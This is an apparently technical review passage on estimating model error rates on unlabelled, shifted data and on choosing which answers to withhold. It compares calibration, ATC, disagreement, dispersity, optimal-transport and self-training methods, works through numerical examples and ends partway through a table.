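If the confidence scores are calibrated on the target data, the target error rate is one minus their average. But *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) warns that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, especially after a distribution shift. The usual remedy is to correct the scores using the labelled source data and hope that the correction still works on the target.

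Temperature scaling divides the classifier's raw scores by a number, the temperature, before converting them to probabilities. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe a version that sets the temperature so that mean confidence on the source equals accuracy on the source. A simpler correction, called the difference of confidences, takes the gap between mean confidence and accuracy on the source and subtracts it from every confidence score. If a model has a mean confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 90% on the source, the gap is 5 points, so a mean confidence of 88% on the target gives an estimated target accuracy of 83%.

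Covariate shift can break calibration even though it doesn't change the chance of error on any given input. Suppose half of the source scans at confidence 0.9 are sharp, with a 5% chance of error, and half are blurred, with a 15% chance. Then 90% of the answers are right, so the score is calibrated. If the target contains only blurred scans, the confidence is still 0.9 but the accuracy is 85%. Weighting the source errors to match the target's mix of sharp and blurred scans would give the correct figure, but matching only its confidence scores would not.

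If the scores stay calibrated at every confidence level, the model can keep its abstention threshold, and the average confidence on the answered inputs gives the selective risk. A correction that is right only on average isn't enough. In the example of 1,000 inputs, suppose the scores of the 800 most confident inputs are calibrated but those of the other 200 are 25 points too high. The average gap is 5 points, so subtracting 5 points from every score gives the correct overall risk. But it raises the estimated selective risk on the 800 answered inputs to 9.375%, when the true value is 4.375%.

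Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues found that classifiers trained on many examples of some classes and few of others often mistake rare classes for common ones and seldom do the reverse. Their confidence therefore tends to be too high when they predict a common class and too low when they predict a rare one. A single temperature can make these two errors cancel on average, but both remain.

For example, suppose a model calls 90% of skin lesions benign with 92% confidence, and 90% of these answers are right. It calls the other 10% malignant with 62% confidence, and 80% of these answers are right. Its mean confidence and its accuracy are both 89%. A clinic for high-risk patients then uses the model, and half of its answers there are "malignant". If each kind of answer is as reliable as before, the accuracy is 85%, but the mean confidence is only 77%. A user who accepts a 30% chance of error, and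 so withholds answers with confidence below 70%, would also withhold every "malignant" answer, although 80% of them are right.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* addresses this with a tool called MOVAL, which fits a separate correction for each predicted class. In the clinic, this would give the correct 85%. MOVAL needs enough labelled source examples of every class, and the paper suggests pooling classes when some are too rare.

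### Average Thresholded Confidence

Garg and colleagues proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which uses confidence as a score to compare with a threshold, not as a probability. ATC sets the threshold on the labelled source data so that the share of inputs scoring below it equals the source error rate. The estimated target error rate is then the share of target inputs scoring below the same threshold. The score can be computed from the largest output probability or from the entropy of all the output probabilities.

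We can use the example of 1,000 inputs to see how well this method would work as an abstention rule. The error rate is 10.25%, so the threshold has to put 102.5 inputs below it. These are the 50 inputs at confidence 0.55 and 52.5 of the 150 at 0.70, chosen at random among ties. The method flags the right number of inputs, but on average they include only 22.5 + 15.75 = 38.25 of the 102.5 expected errors. If the model abstained on the flagged inputs, its selective risk would be 7.2%.

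No other rule with the same coverage could do better in this example, since ATC withholds the inputs with the highest pointwise errors. The count is right because the 64.25 errors above the threshold happen to equal the 64.25 right answers below it. ATC estimates the target error rate correctly when this balance also holds on the target:

P(below threshold and right) = P(above threshold and wrong).

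The balance can fail even when every confidence score remains calibrated. With the harder mix of inputs used earlier (400, 300, 225 and 75 in the four groups), average confidence gives the correct error rate of 13.5%. ATC gives 15.4%, because it flags all 75 of the least confident inputs and 35% of the next 225. Its estimate is further off in more extreme cases. If every target input had a confidence of 0.90, ATC would estimate an error rate of zero instead of 10%, and if every input had a confidence of 0.55, it would estimate 100% instead of 45%.

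ATC's tendency to overreact may also be why it works well in practice. Networks often make more errors on unfamiliar data than their confidence implies, so average confidence tends to underestimate the rise in error. In the example, ATC's estimate rises by 5.1 points and the average-confidence estimate by 3.3. If the model had become overconfident on the harder inputs, ATC's estimate might have been closer to the true rise in error.

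Garg and colleagues give an artificial case where ATC is exactly right. Each input has one reliable feature and one misleading feature, which usually points to the correct label in the source data but may do so less often in the target. A linear classifier uses both features and makes mistakes only when the misleading one points to the wrong label and the reliable one is weak. Its scores are then also close to zero. The threshold therefore flags inputs only from the group whose misleading feature points to the wrong label, and it flags as many of them as the classifier gets wrong. When the target contains more inputs from this group, the overall flagged share and the overall error rate grow by the same factor, so the estimate stays correct.

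Average confidence fails in this case because the classifier is badly calibrated. But up to half of the answers that ATC flags are right, since the flagged scores lie on both sides of zero. ATC's estimate also becomes too optimistic if the reliable feature covers a narrow enough range in the target data, because ATC then counts fewer right answers as errors.

### Disagreement between retrained networks

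*Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that two copies of a network trained on the same data, with only the random starting weights or the order of the examples changed, disagree on unlabelled images about as often as each of them is wrong. This is surprising because two networks with a 10% error rate could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of the images. Nakkiran and Bansal had reported the same near-equality in 2020 for networks trained on separate data, but one would expect networks trained on the same images to agree much more.

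The networks' disagreement rate matched their error rate only approximately. Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on 10,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. When only the order of the training images differed, the average error rate was 33.5% and the average disagreement rate was 30.2%. When the networks had separate training images, the averages were 34.1% and 35.4%.

Their explanation is that the networks together form a calibrated ensemble. Imagine training a very large number of networks, and let q be the share that answer "ill" for a given scan. The ensemble is calibrated if, among all scans with the same q, a share q of the patients really are ill. Take the scans with one value of q. Two networks picked at random disagree when the first answers "ill" and the second "healthy", or the reverse, which has probability

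q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q).

Now compare one network with the labels. A share q of the patients are ill, and the network is wrong about them with probability 1 − q. The remaining share 1 − q are healthy, and it is wrong about them with probability q. Its error rate is therefore

q(1 − q) + (1 − q)q = 2q(1 − q),

the same as the disagreement. Averaging over all values of q gives the result for the whole population. In effect, the true label behaves like the answer of one more network from the ensemble. The result concerns the average error of a single network. If q is 0.9, that error is 18%, while a majority vote of the networks is wrong only 10% of the time.

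The same disagreement rate leads to very different conclusions under this assumption than under the previous section's conditional independence. Suppose two networks disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions and have equal error rates below 50%. For the calibrated ensemble, suppose also that 90% of its networks agree on each question.

| | Conditionally independent errors | Calibrated ensemble |
|---|---|---|
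| Error rate of each network | 10% | 18% |
| Share of the first network's errors on which the second disagrees | 90% | 50% |
| Selective risk after abstaining on disagreements | 1.2% | 11.0% |

With two classes and a calibrated ensemble, exactly half of a network's errors fall on inputs where it disagrees with a second network, whatever the value of q. When the two disagree, each is equally likely to be right.

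Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that this explanation is circular. They show that expected disagreement is the error rate implied by the ensemble's own probabilities, so assuming that these probabilities are calibrated comes close to assuming the conclusion. Checking calibration on the target data requires target labels, and with those labels one can measure the error rate directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the objection.

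Kirsch and Gal also tested whether one can assume calibration. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and evaluated them on its test images and on CINIC-10, a related dataset that includes photographs from another source. Calibration worsened as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, even within the CIFAR-10 test set, and it was worse overall on CINIC-10. So the assumption is least reliable on images where the networks disagree strongly, which is where a user most needs a warning.

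One result from the same experiment favours the method. As disagreement grew, the gap between disagreement and error levelled off, although calibration kept getting worse. The method needs only the total to be right, so overconfidence at some values of q can cancel underconfidence at others. Jiang and colleagues' bound also shows that calibration error and the gap are only loosely connected. For networks that differed only in the order of their training images, the calibration error allowed a gap of about 10 percentage points, but the actual gap was 3.3. Disagreement may therefore estimate error better than the theory justifies, but without an explanation it is hard to know when it will stop working.

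Jiang and colleagues compared disagreement with error on pictures of seven kinds of object in four styles (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). They took networks already trained on other images, trained them further on one style, and tested them on the others. Disagreement roughly matched error except when networks went from photographs to cartoons or sketches, or from sketches to photographs, and nothing in the unlabelled images identified those three cases in advance.

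### The first comparisons

In 2022, Garg and colleagues compared ATC with the other methods on images and text. The table gives the average difference between the estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after temperature scaling on the source data. The ATC figures use entropy as the score. The last two rows use categories built from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

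| Target data | Importance weighting | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with blur, noise and similar corruptions | 10.20 | 11.91 | 11.08 | 6.55 | 3.87 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.50 | 6.02 | 5.76 | 6.23 | 0.80 |
| Amazon product reviews | 2.29 | 2.38 | 2.28 | 17.87 | 1.59 |
| Online comments | 10.80 | 11.03 | 10.99 | 16.65 | 7.14 |
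| Living things, same kinds as in training | 11.05 | 10.46 | 10.14 | 9.87 | 4.21 |
| Living things, new kinds | 26.96 | 26.11 | 25.73 | 23.53 | 11.39 |

ATC was the most accurate in every row, usually by a wide margin. Disagreement was second best on corrupted photographs and by far the worst on text. The text classifiers all started from the same pretrained language model, which may have led the two copies to make the same mistakes. But this can't fully explain the poor result on text, because in Jiang and colleagues' experiments pretraining often made disagreement match error more closely.

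In the last row, the categories are the same as in training but contain new kinds of members. Every method was much worse here, and ATC missed the true accuracy by 11 points on average. One possible remedy is to collect labels from a few shifted datasets and learn how an estimate relates to the true accuracy. Garg and colleagues tried this with the difference of confidences, using shifted pictures of the familiar kinds. The learned relation did not hold for the new kinds. Using it reduced the average error on them from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but ATC had an error of 10.2 without any such training.

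### Confidence and the spread of answers

After a distribution shift, a classifier may assign nearly every input to the same few classes with high confidence. Average confidence cannot detect this because each input's confidence is computed separately. *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) combines confidence with dispersity, how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes.

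Their best score uses a table of the model's output probabilities, with one row for each input and one column for each class. The score is the table's nuclear norm, which is the sum of its singular values, divided by the largest value that norm could take. Singular values measure how much of the table lies along each independent direction. With ten classes and many inputs, the score is 1 if the model is certain of every answer and uses all classes equally. If it is certain but always gives the same answer, the score is about 0.32, although the average confidence is still 100%. If it gives every class a probability of 10% on every input, the score is 0.1.

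Deng and colleagues compared 12 scores on images with many kinds of corruption. For each classifier, they rescaled the score and the true accuracy, then measured how well a straight line relates the two, with 1 meaning a perfect fit. The nuclear norm averaged 0.984, ATC 0.891 and average confidence 0.863. ATC did slightly better than the nuclear norm on corruptions that imitate depth and camera movement.

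These figures can't be compared with errors in percentage points, because an estimate that was always 20 points too high could still fit a line perfectly. Converting a nuclear norm into an accuracy requires fitting the line on labelled datasets, for example ones made by artificially corrupting labelled source images. In Deng and colleagues' tests, several real datasets lay close to a line fitted this way, so the relation held for at least some natural changes as well as for artificial corruptions.

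Dispersity is a sign of accuracy only if the correct answers are also spread across the classes. In a screening clinic where nearly everyone is healthy, a model that answers "healthy" almost every time may be accurate. When Deng and colleagues made some classes much rarer than others in the test data, the nuclear norm became unreliable once the rarest class was less than 40% as common as the most common one. Average confidence and the difference of confidences were hardly affected.

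They also used the scores to rank models on the same unlabelled data. ATC ranked 180 ImageNet classifiers almost perfectly on a newly collected version of the test set, with a rank correlation of 0.99. For 45 tumour-detection models tested on tissue slides from a different source, its correlation fell to 0.11, compared with 0.77 for the nuclear norm. A threshold learned on slides from one source was apparently of little use on slides from another.

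Another group of methods compares the model's answers with the label frequencies in the source data. Optimal transport assigns a label to each target input so that the labels appear in their source proportions and the average mismatch is as small as possible. The mismatch is the difference between the model's probabilities and certainty in the assigned label. Suppose two classes are equally common in the source, and on the target the model answers "healthy" every time with 90% confidence. Half the inputs must then be assigned "ill", with a mismatch of 0.9 each, and the other half "healthy", with a mismatch of 0.1. The average mismatch is 0.5, so the estimated error rate is 50%, whereas average confidence gives an estimate of 10%. The 50% estimate is correct if the two classes are still equally common in the target. If everyone in the target population is healthy, the true error rate is zero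 and optimal transport overestimates it.

*Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) tested an estimator of this type on radar detectors. As the mix of a detector's answers moved further from the source mix, the estimator was affected less than average confidence was. Most of its estimates were within 10 percentage points of the true error rate.

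Dispersity and the required label proportions are little help with abstention. They can show that a model answers "healthy" too often, but many different sets of patients could account for the excess. In the example above, all the inputs have the same probabilities, so optimal transport's choice of which half to match with "ill" is arbitrary.

### Comparisons in 2026

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared most of these methods on 18 image test sets, using several kinds of network saved at different stages of training. The table gives the average error of the estimates in percentage points. The ATC figures use the largest output probability as the score.

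| Method | All 18 test sets | Handwritten digits | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance weighting | 13.76 | 6.86 | 3.66 |
| Average confidence | 12.30 | 1.97 | 4.00 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.70 | 1.96 | 3.63 |
| Disagreement | 14.87 | 25.05 | 6.04 |
| ATC | 8.45 | 10.27 | 2.60 |
| Optimal transport | 7.65 | 6.04 | 8.02 |
| Optimal transport with a threshold | 6.72 | 13.81 | 8.76 |
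| FRAP | 6.53 | 12.42 | 3.42 |

ATC again did better on average than the older methods, and thresholded optimal transport did better still, but the ranking varied greatly between datasets. Optimal transport had the largest errors on satellite images, possibly because the label frequencies had changed. On handwritten digits, average confidence was off by 2 points and ATC by 10. Garg and colleagues had found the opposite on digits, with errors of about 15 points for average confidence and 2.4 for the same version of ATC. The two studies used different networks, which may be enough to explain the reversal. Without target labels, a user can't tell which study's result is more likely to hold for their own data.

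Li, Zhao and colleagues propose FRAP, which uses a second model with much broader training. They used CLIP, which matches images with descriptions. CLIP's raw scores are nearly the same for every class, so FRAP first rescales them to make CLIP's probabilities as similar as possible to the deployed model's. It then averages the two sets of probabilities, giving more weight to whichever model is more confident on that image, and scores each image by how closely the deployed model's probabilities match the average. As in ATC, it then sets a threshold so that the share of source images scoring below it equals the source error rate. The share of target images scoring below the same threshold is the estimated target error.

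FRAP leads thresholded optimal transport by only 0.19 points and was the best method on just 6 of the 18 test sets. The outside model may also contribute less than expected. When Li, Zhao and colleagues replaced CLIP with random predictions, the average error was 8.10 points, still below ATC's 8.45. Treating CLIP's answers as correct labels gave an error of 10.32 points. Some of FRAP's accuracy therefore comes from how it combines and thresholds the probabilities. Better calibration of the outside model did not guarantee better estimates, since a fixed rescaling gave lower calibration error in several cases but a slightly higher estimation error.

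Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues tested their separate corrections for each class on 197 shifted datasets. Most contained corrupted photographs from collections in which some classes had 100 times as many training examples as others. Seven contained images of skin lesions from institutions that had not supplied the training data. Using a separate threshold for each class reduced ATC's average error from 4.38 to 3.50 points, or from 4.45 to 2.93 when temperature scaling was applied first. Correcting each class separately improved temperature scaling on its own only slightly, from 7.33 to 7.06.

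The separate corrections also allow estimates of measures other than accuracy. This matters when a disease is rare, because a model that labels everyone healthy is highly accurate but misses every case. For sensitivity, the share of true cases that a model finds, the corrections reduced the average estimation error from 20.4 to 15.0 points. With an error that large, the estimate still can't reliably distinguish a model that finds 80% of cases from one that finds 95%. The corrections also had limited effect on a target containing only the two rarest classes, where the average error in estimated accuracy fell from 27.0 to 21.7 points.

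An estimate that is off by 6 or 7 points on average is good enough for noticing that a model has started to fail on half its inputs, but too coarse for many decisions about abstention. A user who wants a selective risk of 5% cannot rely on an estimate that could easily be 6 points off.

### Language models

The text classifiers in Garg and colleagues' comparison sort reviews and comments into fixed classes. A language model's free-form answers are harder to assess, because someone has to judge each one before anyone can count errors. Developers often have another language model judge the answers, and check its verdicts against a small set that people have marked. To apply the result of that check to new answers, they again have to decide what stays the same between the marked answers and the new ones.

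Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. On the marked set, 75% of the answers are right, so the judge accepts 72.5% of them. Among the accepted answers 93.1% are right, and among the rejected ones 27.3% are right. A new model is right only half the time, and the judge accepts 55% of its answers. If we assume that accepted and rejected answers are as reliable as before, we get an accuracy of 0.55 × 93.1% + 0.45 × 27.3%, or about 63.5%. If we assume instead that the judge treats right and wrong answers as before, then

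accuracy = (0.55 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) = 50%,

which is correct. The first assumption resembles covariate shift, with the verdict as the input, and the second resembles label shift.

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) examined this in simulations. True accuracy was 50% on the test answers and varied from 25% to 75% on the marked set, while the judge's behaviour on right and wrong answers stayed the same. The second kind of estimate remained unbiased, but most of the other estimators considered were biased because they require equal accuracy in both sets.

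Kim and colleagues found that a judge tends to accept a model's mistakes when it makes the same ones itself. With real models, the acceptance rates measured on one model's answers may therefore be wrong for another's.

A developer might also use the judge to decide which answers to withhold. On the marked set, withholding the rejected answers gives a selective risk of 6.9%. The same rule gives 18.2% for the new model, because more of its answers are wrong to begin with. The developer can calculate this figure without new labels from the corrected accuracy of 50% and the judge's two acceptance rates, as long as those rates are the same for the new model.

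## Why a correct average does not show which answers are wrong

Risk estimation depends on the average of the confidence scores, while abstention depends mainly on their order, so the same scores can work well for one and badly for the other. For example, Average Thresholded Confidence estimates the error rate correctly whenever the number of right answers it flags as wrong equals the number of wrong answers it misses.

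### Four scores for the same inputs

In the example of 1,000 inputs, each confidence score is the true chance that the answer is right. Suppose the scores change but the answers stay the same, so the error rate is still 10.25%.

If every answer gets a confidence of 0.8975, the estimated risk is still exactly 10.25%. The score is even calibrated, because 89.75% of the answers with that confidence are right. But it is the same for every answer, so it can't be used to choose which ones to withhold. A hospital that can review 200 cases would have to pick them at random, and the error rate among the other 800 would stay at 10.25% instead of falling to 4.375%.

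If every original error estimate is divided by four, 0.01 becomes 0.0025 and 0.45 becomes 0.1125. The order is unchanged, so the hospital would review the same 200 cases, but the estimated risk falls to 2.56%. A user who sets a maximum acceptable chance of error, rather than a number of reviews, would also withhold too few answers. At a threshold of 0.10, the model would answer 950 inputs instead of 800, including 150 with a 30% chance of being wrong.

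The last score comes from shuffling the original scores at random among the inputs. Mean confidence still equals accuracy, so the estimated risk is exact. The scores also seem to separate easy inputs from hard ones, but they contain no information about which are which. The table compares the four scores when the model answers 80% of the inputs.

| Score | Estimated risk | Estimated selective risk | True selective risk |
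|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.25% | 4.375% | 4.375% |
| Same for every input | 10.25% | 10.25% | 10.25% |
| Error estimates divided by four | 2.56% | 1.09% | 4.375% |
| Shuffled | 10.25% | 4.375% | 10.25% |

A confidence score can estimate both overall and selective risk if its mean equals the accuracy on the answered inputs at every threshold the user applies, including one low enough for the model to answer everything. Subtracting mean confidence from 1 then gives the overall risk at that lowest threshold and the selective risk at the others.

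The same condition ensures that abstaining helps. Suppose mean confidence equals accuracy both across all the model's answers and across those with confidence above 0.8. By subtraction, the two must also be equal across the withheld answers. Since the withheld answers have lower confidence, they are right less often. A score that is the same for every input can also meet the condition, but no threshold can divide the inputs, so abstaining can't improve accuracy.

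If the condition holds at every possible threshold, the score is calibrated at every confidence level. A user with a single threshold only needs overconfidence on some answers to cancel underconfidence on others, separately among the answered inputs and among the withheld ones.

In *Calibrated Selective Classification*, Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022) use abstention to make a model calibrated on the inputs it answers. Their model abstains when its confidence is likely to be inaccurate, even if it is high. In their example, a patient has a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. "No cancer" is probably the right answer, but the doctor needs to know about the 30% risk, and a model that answers only clear cases would not report it.

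Fisch and colleagues train a second network to choose which inputs to accept, so as to minimise calibration error while keeping coverage above a required level. Because the distribution shift isn't known in advance, they train this network on source data distorted in many different ways. Across several image and lung cancer tasks, the method reduced calibration error, measured over all coverage levels, by 18% to 25% compared with the usual rules, such as withholding the least confident answers. They acknowledge that it may not generalise to shifts unlike the distortions used in training. The method also isn't designed to achieve a low error rate, so it can accept an input answered with 55% confidence if that confidence is accurate.

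### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

A deployed model often receives a mixture of inputs like those it was trained on and inputs unlike them. Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020), in *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift*, studied such a mixture using the language model BERT. They trained it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia passages, each answered by a phrase from the passage. Half the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other collections, which included questions about news articles and trivia. The model correctly answered 81% of the SQuAD questions and 18% to 48% of those from the other collections.

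When the model's confidence was 0.6, it was right on about 80% of the familiar questions but only 45% of the unfamiliar ones. If the questions at that confidence were split evenly between the two groups, 62.5% of the answers would be right. The confidence would look almost calibrated, although it would be 20 points too low for the familiar questions and 15 points too high for the unfamiliar ones.

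To correct this, Kamath and colleagues trained a second model to predict whether BERT's answer was right. Its inputs were the passage length, the answer length and BERT's five highest probabilities. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions and 1,600 from a collection other than the one used in the test. The table gives the largest coverage at which 80% of the answers were right, averaged over all 20 pairings of collections.

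| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| BERT's own probability | 48.2% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% |
| Second model, trained on SQuAD and another collection | 56.1% |
| Perfect selection | 74.9% |

Perfect selection means answering every question the model would get right before any it would get wrong. The model was right on about 60% of the questions, so even perfect selection could not answer every question with 80% accuracy.

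The second model's advantage almost disappeared when the test questions were all familiar or all unfamiliar. This fits the example of dividing every error estimate by four. If confidence is too high by a similar amount on every question, the ranking hardly changes, but in a mixture the unfamiliar questions rank above familiar ones that are more likely to have right answers. Removing passage length, one of the more useful features, reduced coverage from 56.1% to 51.7%, probably because passage length helps to tell the collections apart.

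These figures measure how well each score ranks the answers, but a better ranking does not determine where to set the threshold. Kamath and colleagues found the threshold that gives 80% accuracy by using the labels of the test questions, which a deployed system would not have.

### Self-training ensembles

In 2021, Chen and colleagues proposed one method for both tasks. It lists the target inputs that the model probably got wrong, and the length of the list gives the estimated error rate.

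The method first trains several new networks, called check models, on the labelled source data. It then lists every target input where the check models' majority vote differs from the deployed model's answer. Next, it trains the check models further on the source data and the listed inputs, each labelled with the majority vote. The listed inputs have a small weight because some of their labels are wrong. The check models then vote again to produce a new list, and the process repeats, usually for five rounds with five check models.

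Repeating the process is meant to find mistakes that the check models share with the deployed model at first. If the majority is right about some of the listed inputs, training on them can make the check models more accurate on similar inputs. On inputs that remain too hard, mistakes can still be found if the check models disagree among themselves, because scattered votes are unlikely to give the deployed model's answer a majority.

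Chen and colleagues proved that the method works if the check models meet three conditions. They must rarely be wrong on inputs the deployed model gets right, they must keep disagreeing with it on the listed inputs, and they must either be right or disagree with one another on its remaining mistakes. In one test on handwritten digits, the check models were wrong on at most 3.4% of the inputs the deployed model got right and agreed with it on less than 1% of the listed inputs.

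The theorem makes no explicit assumption about the target data, but checking the first and third conditions requires target labels.

The table compares the method with simple uses of confidence on 59 pairs of source and target datasets. The first two columns of figures give the average error of the estimated accuracy, in percentage points. The last two give the F1 score for each method's list of answers it judges wrong. F1 is 1 for a perfect list, and it combines the share of listed answers that are wrong with the share of wrong answers that are listed.

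| Target data | Average confidence, error | Check models, error | Low confidence, F1 | Check models, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 40.4 | 2.3 | 0.467 | 0.881 |
| Office objects | 5.4 | 2.9 | 0.281 | 0.767 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 35.3 | 2.2 | 0.505 | 0.872 |
| Wild animals | 38.8 | 3.5 | 0.692 | 0.796 |
| Amazon product reviews | 29.0 | 1.8 | 0.420 | 0.426 |

The check models estimated risk most accurately on the Amazon reviews, but they also produced their worst list of suspected errors there. When a list is about as long as the true number of errors, the F1 score is roughly the share of its entries that are wrong answers. The model must therefore have classified more than half of the listed reviews correctly.

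Suppose a model is wrong on 300 of 1,000 reviews and the method lists 300 reviews as errors. The estimated risk of 30% is exactly right, whichever reviews are on the list. If the list has an F1 score of 0.43, it contains 129 of the errors, and abstaining on the listed reviews lowers the error rate on the rest only to 24.4%. That score is not far above the 0.30 expected from a random list of 300. With an F1 score of 0.88, the list contains 264 of the errors, and the error rate on the rest falls to 5.1%.

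The results in the table come from check models trained to represent source and target inputs in similar ways. This training can make the estimate worse when the label frequencies differ, as they did for the wild animals. On that data, check models that differed only in their random starting weights gave a smaller error of 1.5 points. But these simpler check models were off by 16.4 points on digits, so a user needs to know something about the shift to choose between the two versions. The method also requires the source data and new training for each set of target inputs. That rules it out for a model sold as a black box and means it takes a lot of computation for a large language model.

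### The gap to a perfect selector

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, asked why real selection rules fall short of perfect selection. If a model's accuracy is a, perfect selection makes no errors until the coverage reaches a, and beyond that its accuracy is a divided by the coverage. The selective-classification gap is the difference between this and the actual accuracy at the same coverage. They bound the gap at coverage c by a sum of five terms:

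gap(c) ≤ ε_Bayes(c) + ε_approx(c) + ε_rank(c) + ε_stat(c) + ε_misc(c).

The Bayes term is the average chance of error on the answered inputs if the model always gave the most probable label. The approximation term measures how much worse the model's own answers are than those labels. The ranking term is how much accuracy would rise if the model instead answered the same number of inputs with the lowest pointwise errors. The statistical term comes from measuring the gap on a finite sample, and it halves when the sample is four times as large. The last term covers imperfect training and distribution shift.

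In the example of 1,000 inputs, suppose the model always gives the most probable label. At 80% coverage, the gap with the original scores is 4.375 points, all of it due to Bayes noise, which no score could remove. If every input has the same confidence, the gap grows to 10.25 points, and better ranking could remove 5.875 of them.

However, the terms do not add up to the gap. With equal confidence scores, the Bayes term is 10.25 points and the ranking term is 5.875, for a total of 16.125. This sum counts poor ranking twice, because answering harder inputs also raises the Bayes term. The terms are therefore more useful for listing possible causes of the gap than for measuring how much each one contributes.

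Recalibration often does little for abstention because any correction that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ranking term unchanged. Temperature scaling can change the order slightly when there are more than two classes. Rabanser and Papernot tested it on networks of three sizes, using photographs in 100 categories, and found that it improved calibration but hardly changed the gap. Averaging the outputs of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because it can change the order.

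One way to detect poor ranking is to train another model to predict from the input whether each answer is right. If it predicts this better than the original confidence score, that score has missed some available information. Kamath and colleagues' second model outperformed the original score when it used passage length. The test requires labelled examples, and success on source data doesn't show that the ranking will hold on target data.

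Rabanser and Papernot studied distribution shift using corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs and Camelyon17, a set of tissue images for detecting cancer in which the test images come from a different hospital. The gap widened as the photographs became more corrupted, and the change of hospital also contributed to it. They conclude that abstaining no longer picks out the easy inputs.

A wider gap is weaker evidence that the ranking got worse than it seems, because the gap also depends on accuracy. If a model abstains at random, its gap at 50% coverage is 10 points when its accuracy is 90% and 40 points when its accuracy is 60%, although the ranking is equally uninformative in both cases. The results show that abstaining left more avoidable errors under shift, but part of the increase would have occurred even if the ranking had stayed as good as before.

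### Wrong labels in the training data

Labelled source data can also contain errors. In *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise*, Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed that correcting for label errors on average doesn't reveal which cases they affect. In mortality data on 20,334 patients, they changed 40% of the positive labels to negative and trained a simple classifier. A standard correction for label noise reduced its true error rate from 33.2% to 19.4%. But 19.5% of the labels were still wrong, and for those patients, right answers would look wrong and wrong answers right when compared with their labels. Any of the roughly 70% of patients with a negative label could be one of them.

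Nagaraj and colleagues find doubtful answers by generating many plausible versions of the correct labels, based on an assumed rate of label errors. They train a new model on each version and count how many of the new models disagree with the original on a given input. Unlike the retrained networks in the previous section, these models differ in which labels were assumed to be wrong.

A test of this approach used 992 experiments to find enhancers, which are pieces of DNA that regulate genes. Some of the recorded successes were probably false positives. When the model abstained on the 20% of experiments with the most disagreement, the share of successes among the rest was 10.7% higher than when it abstained based on low confidence.

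Another test involved predicting shock in hospital patients after 20% of the positive labels were changed. When the model abstained on 40% of patients, choosing them by a related score instead of ordinary confidence lowered the error rate among the rest by 6.6%. But the related score uses each test patient's label, which may be wrong, so it has information that the confidence score lacks. A deployed model may not have that label. Both scores assume that the rate and pattern of label errors are known.

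### Measuring the quality of selection

A hospital that has already decided how many cases its doctors will review needs only the selective risk at that coverage. To compare scores more generally, researchers often plot selective risk against coverage and take the area under the curve (AURC), where lower is better. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains AURC as the expected selective risk when coverage is chosen uniformly at random. The curve can use a loss other than the error rate, and *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) recommends this option for tasks where some classes are rare.

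Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that AURC gives too much weight to the most confident mistakes. If the most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk starts at 100% and falls gradually as less confident answers are included. Among 1,000 answers, a mistake ranked first by confidence adds about 11 times as much to AURC as one ranked 500th.

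This can make the worse of two rankings look better. Suppose two models each give ten answers, two of them wrong. When the answers are ranked from most to least confident, the first model's mistakes are in first and tenth place and the second model's are in fourth and sixth. Each model has 16 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer has the higher confidence in eight of the first model's pairs and nine of the second's, so the first ranking is slightly better. But its AURC is worse, at 0.303 compared with 0.174 for the second.

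Traub and colleagues propose replacing selective risk with the share of all inputs that the model answers wrongly, where a withheld input counts as no error. The area under this curve is called AUGRC, and for right-or-wrong scoring it equals

AUGRC = (1 − u)·a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²,

where a is the accuracy and u is the chance that a random right answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one. Raising either improves the result. In the example of ten answers, the first model now does better, with 0.10 against 0.11. A mistake in first place counts only twice as much as one in the middle.

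Traub and colleagues tested 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and the top three changed on five of them when they used AUGRC instead of AURC. On CIFAR-10, one method scored better on AURC than another despite lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking, largely because the other had made a few very confident mistakes. The images behind the most confident mistakes were ambiguous or mislabeled. Similarly, when Kamath and colleagues examined 100 highly confident mistakes in one of their pairings, 62% of the answers were valid alternatives or differed only slightly from the expected phrase.

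AUGRC is the better choice for a general comparison, but it isn't always closer to what a user needs. A user who accepts only the three most confident of the ten answers would get one wrong answer from the first model and none from the second. Both areas average over coverages that this user will never choose.

Neither area can be calculated from confidence scores alone unless those scores are known to be right. One could compute the area without labels by treating one minus the confidence as each answer's chance of error, or by using Chow's relation to get the errors left at each threshold. The table shows the result for the four scores in the example.

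| Score | True AURC | AURC from confidence | True AUGRC | AUGRC from confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.83% | 2.83% | 2.04% | 2.04% |
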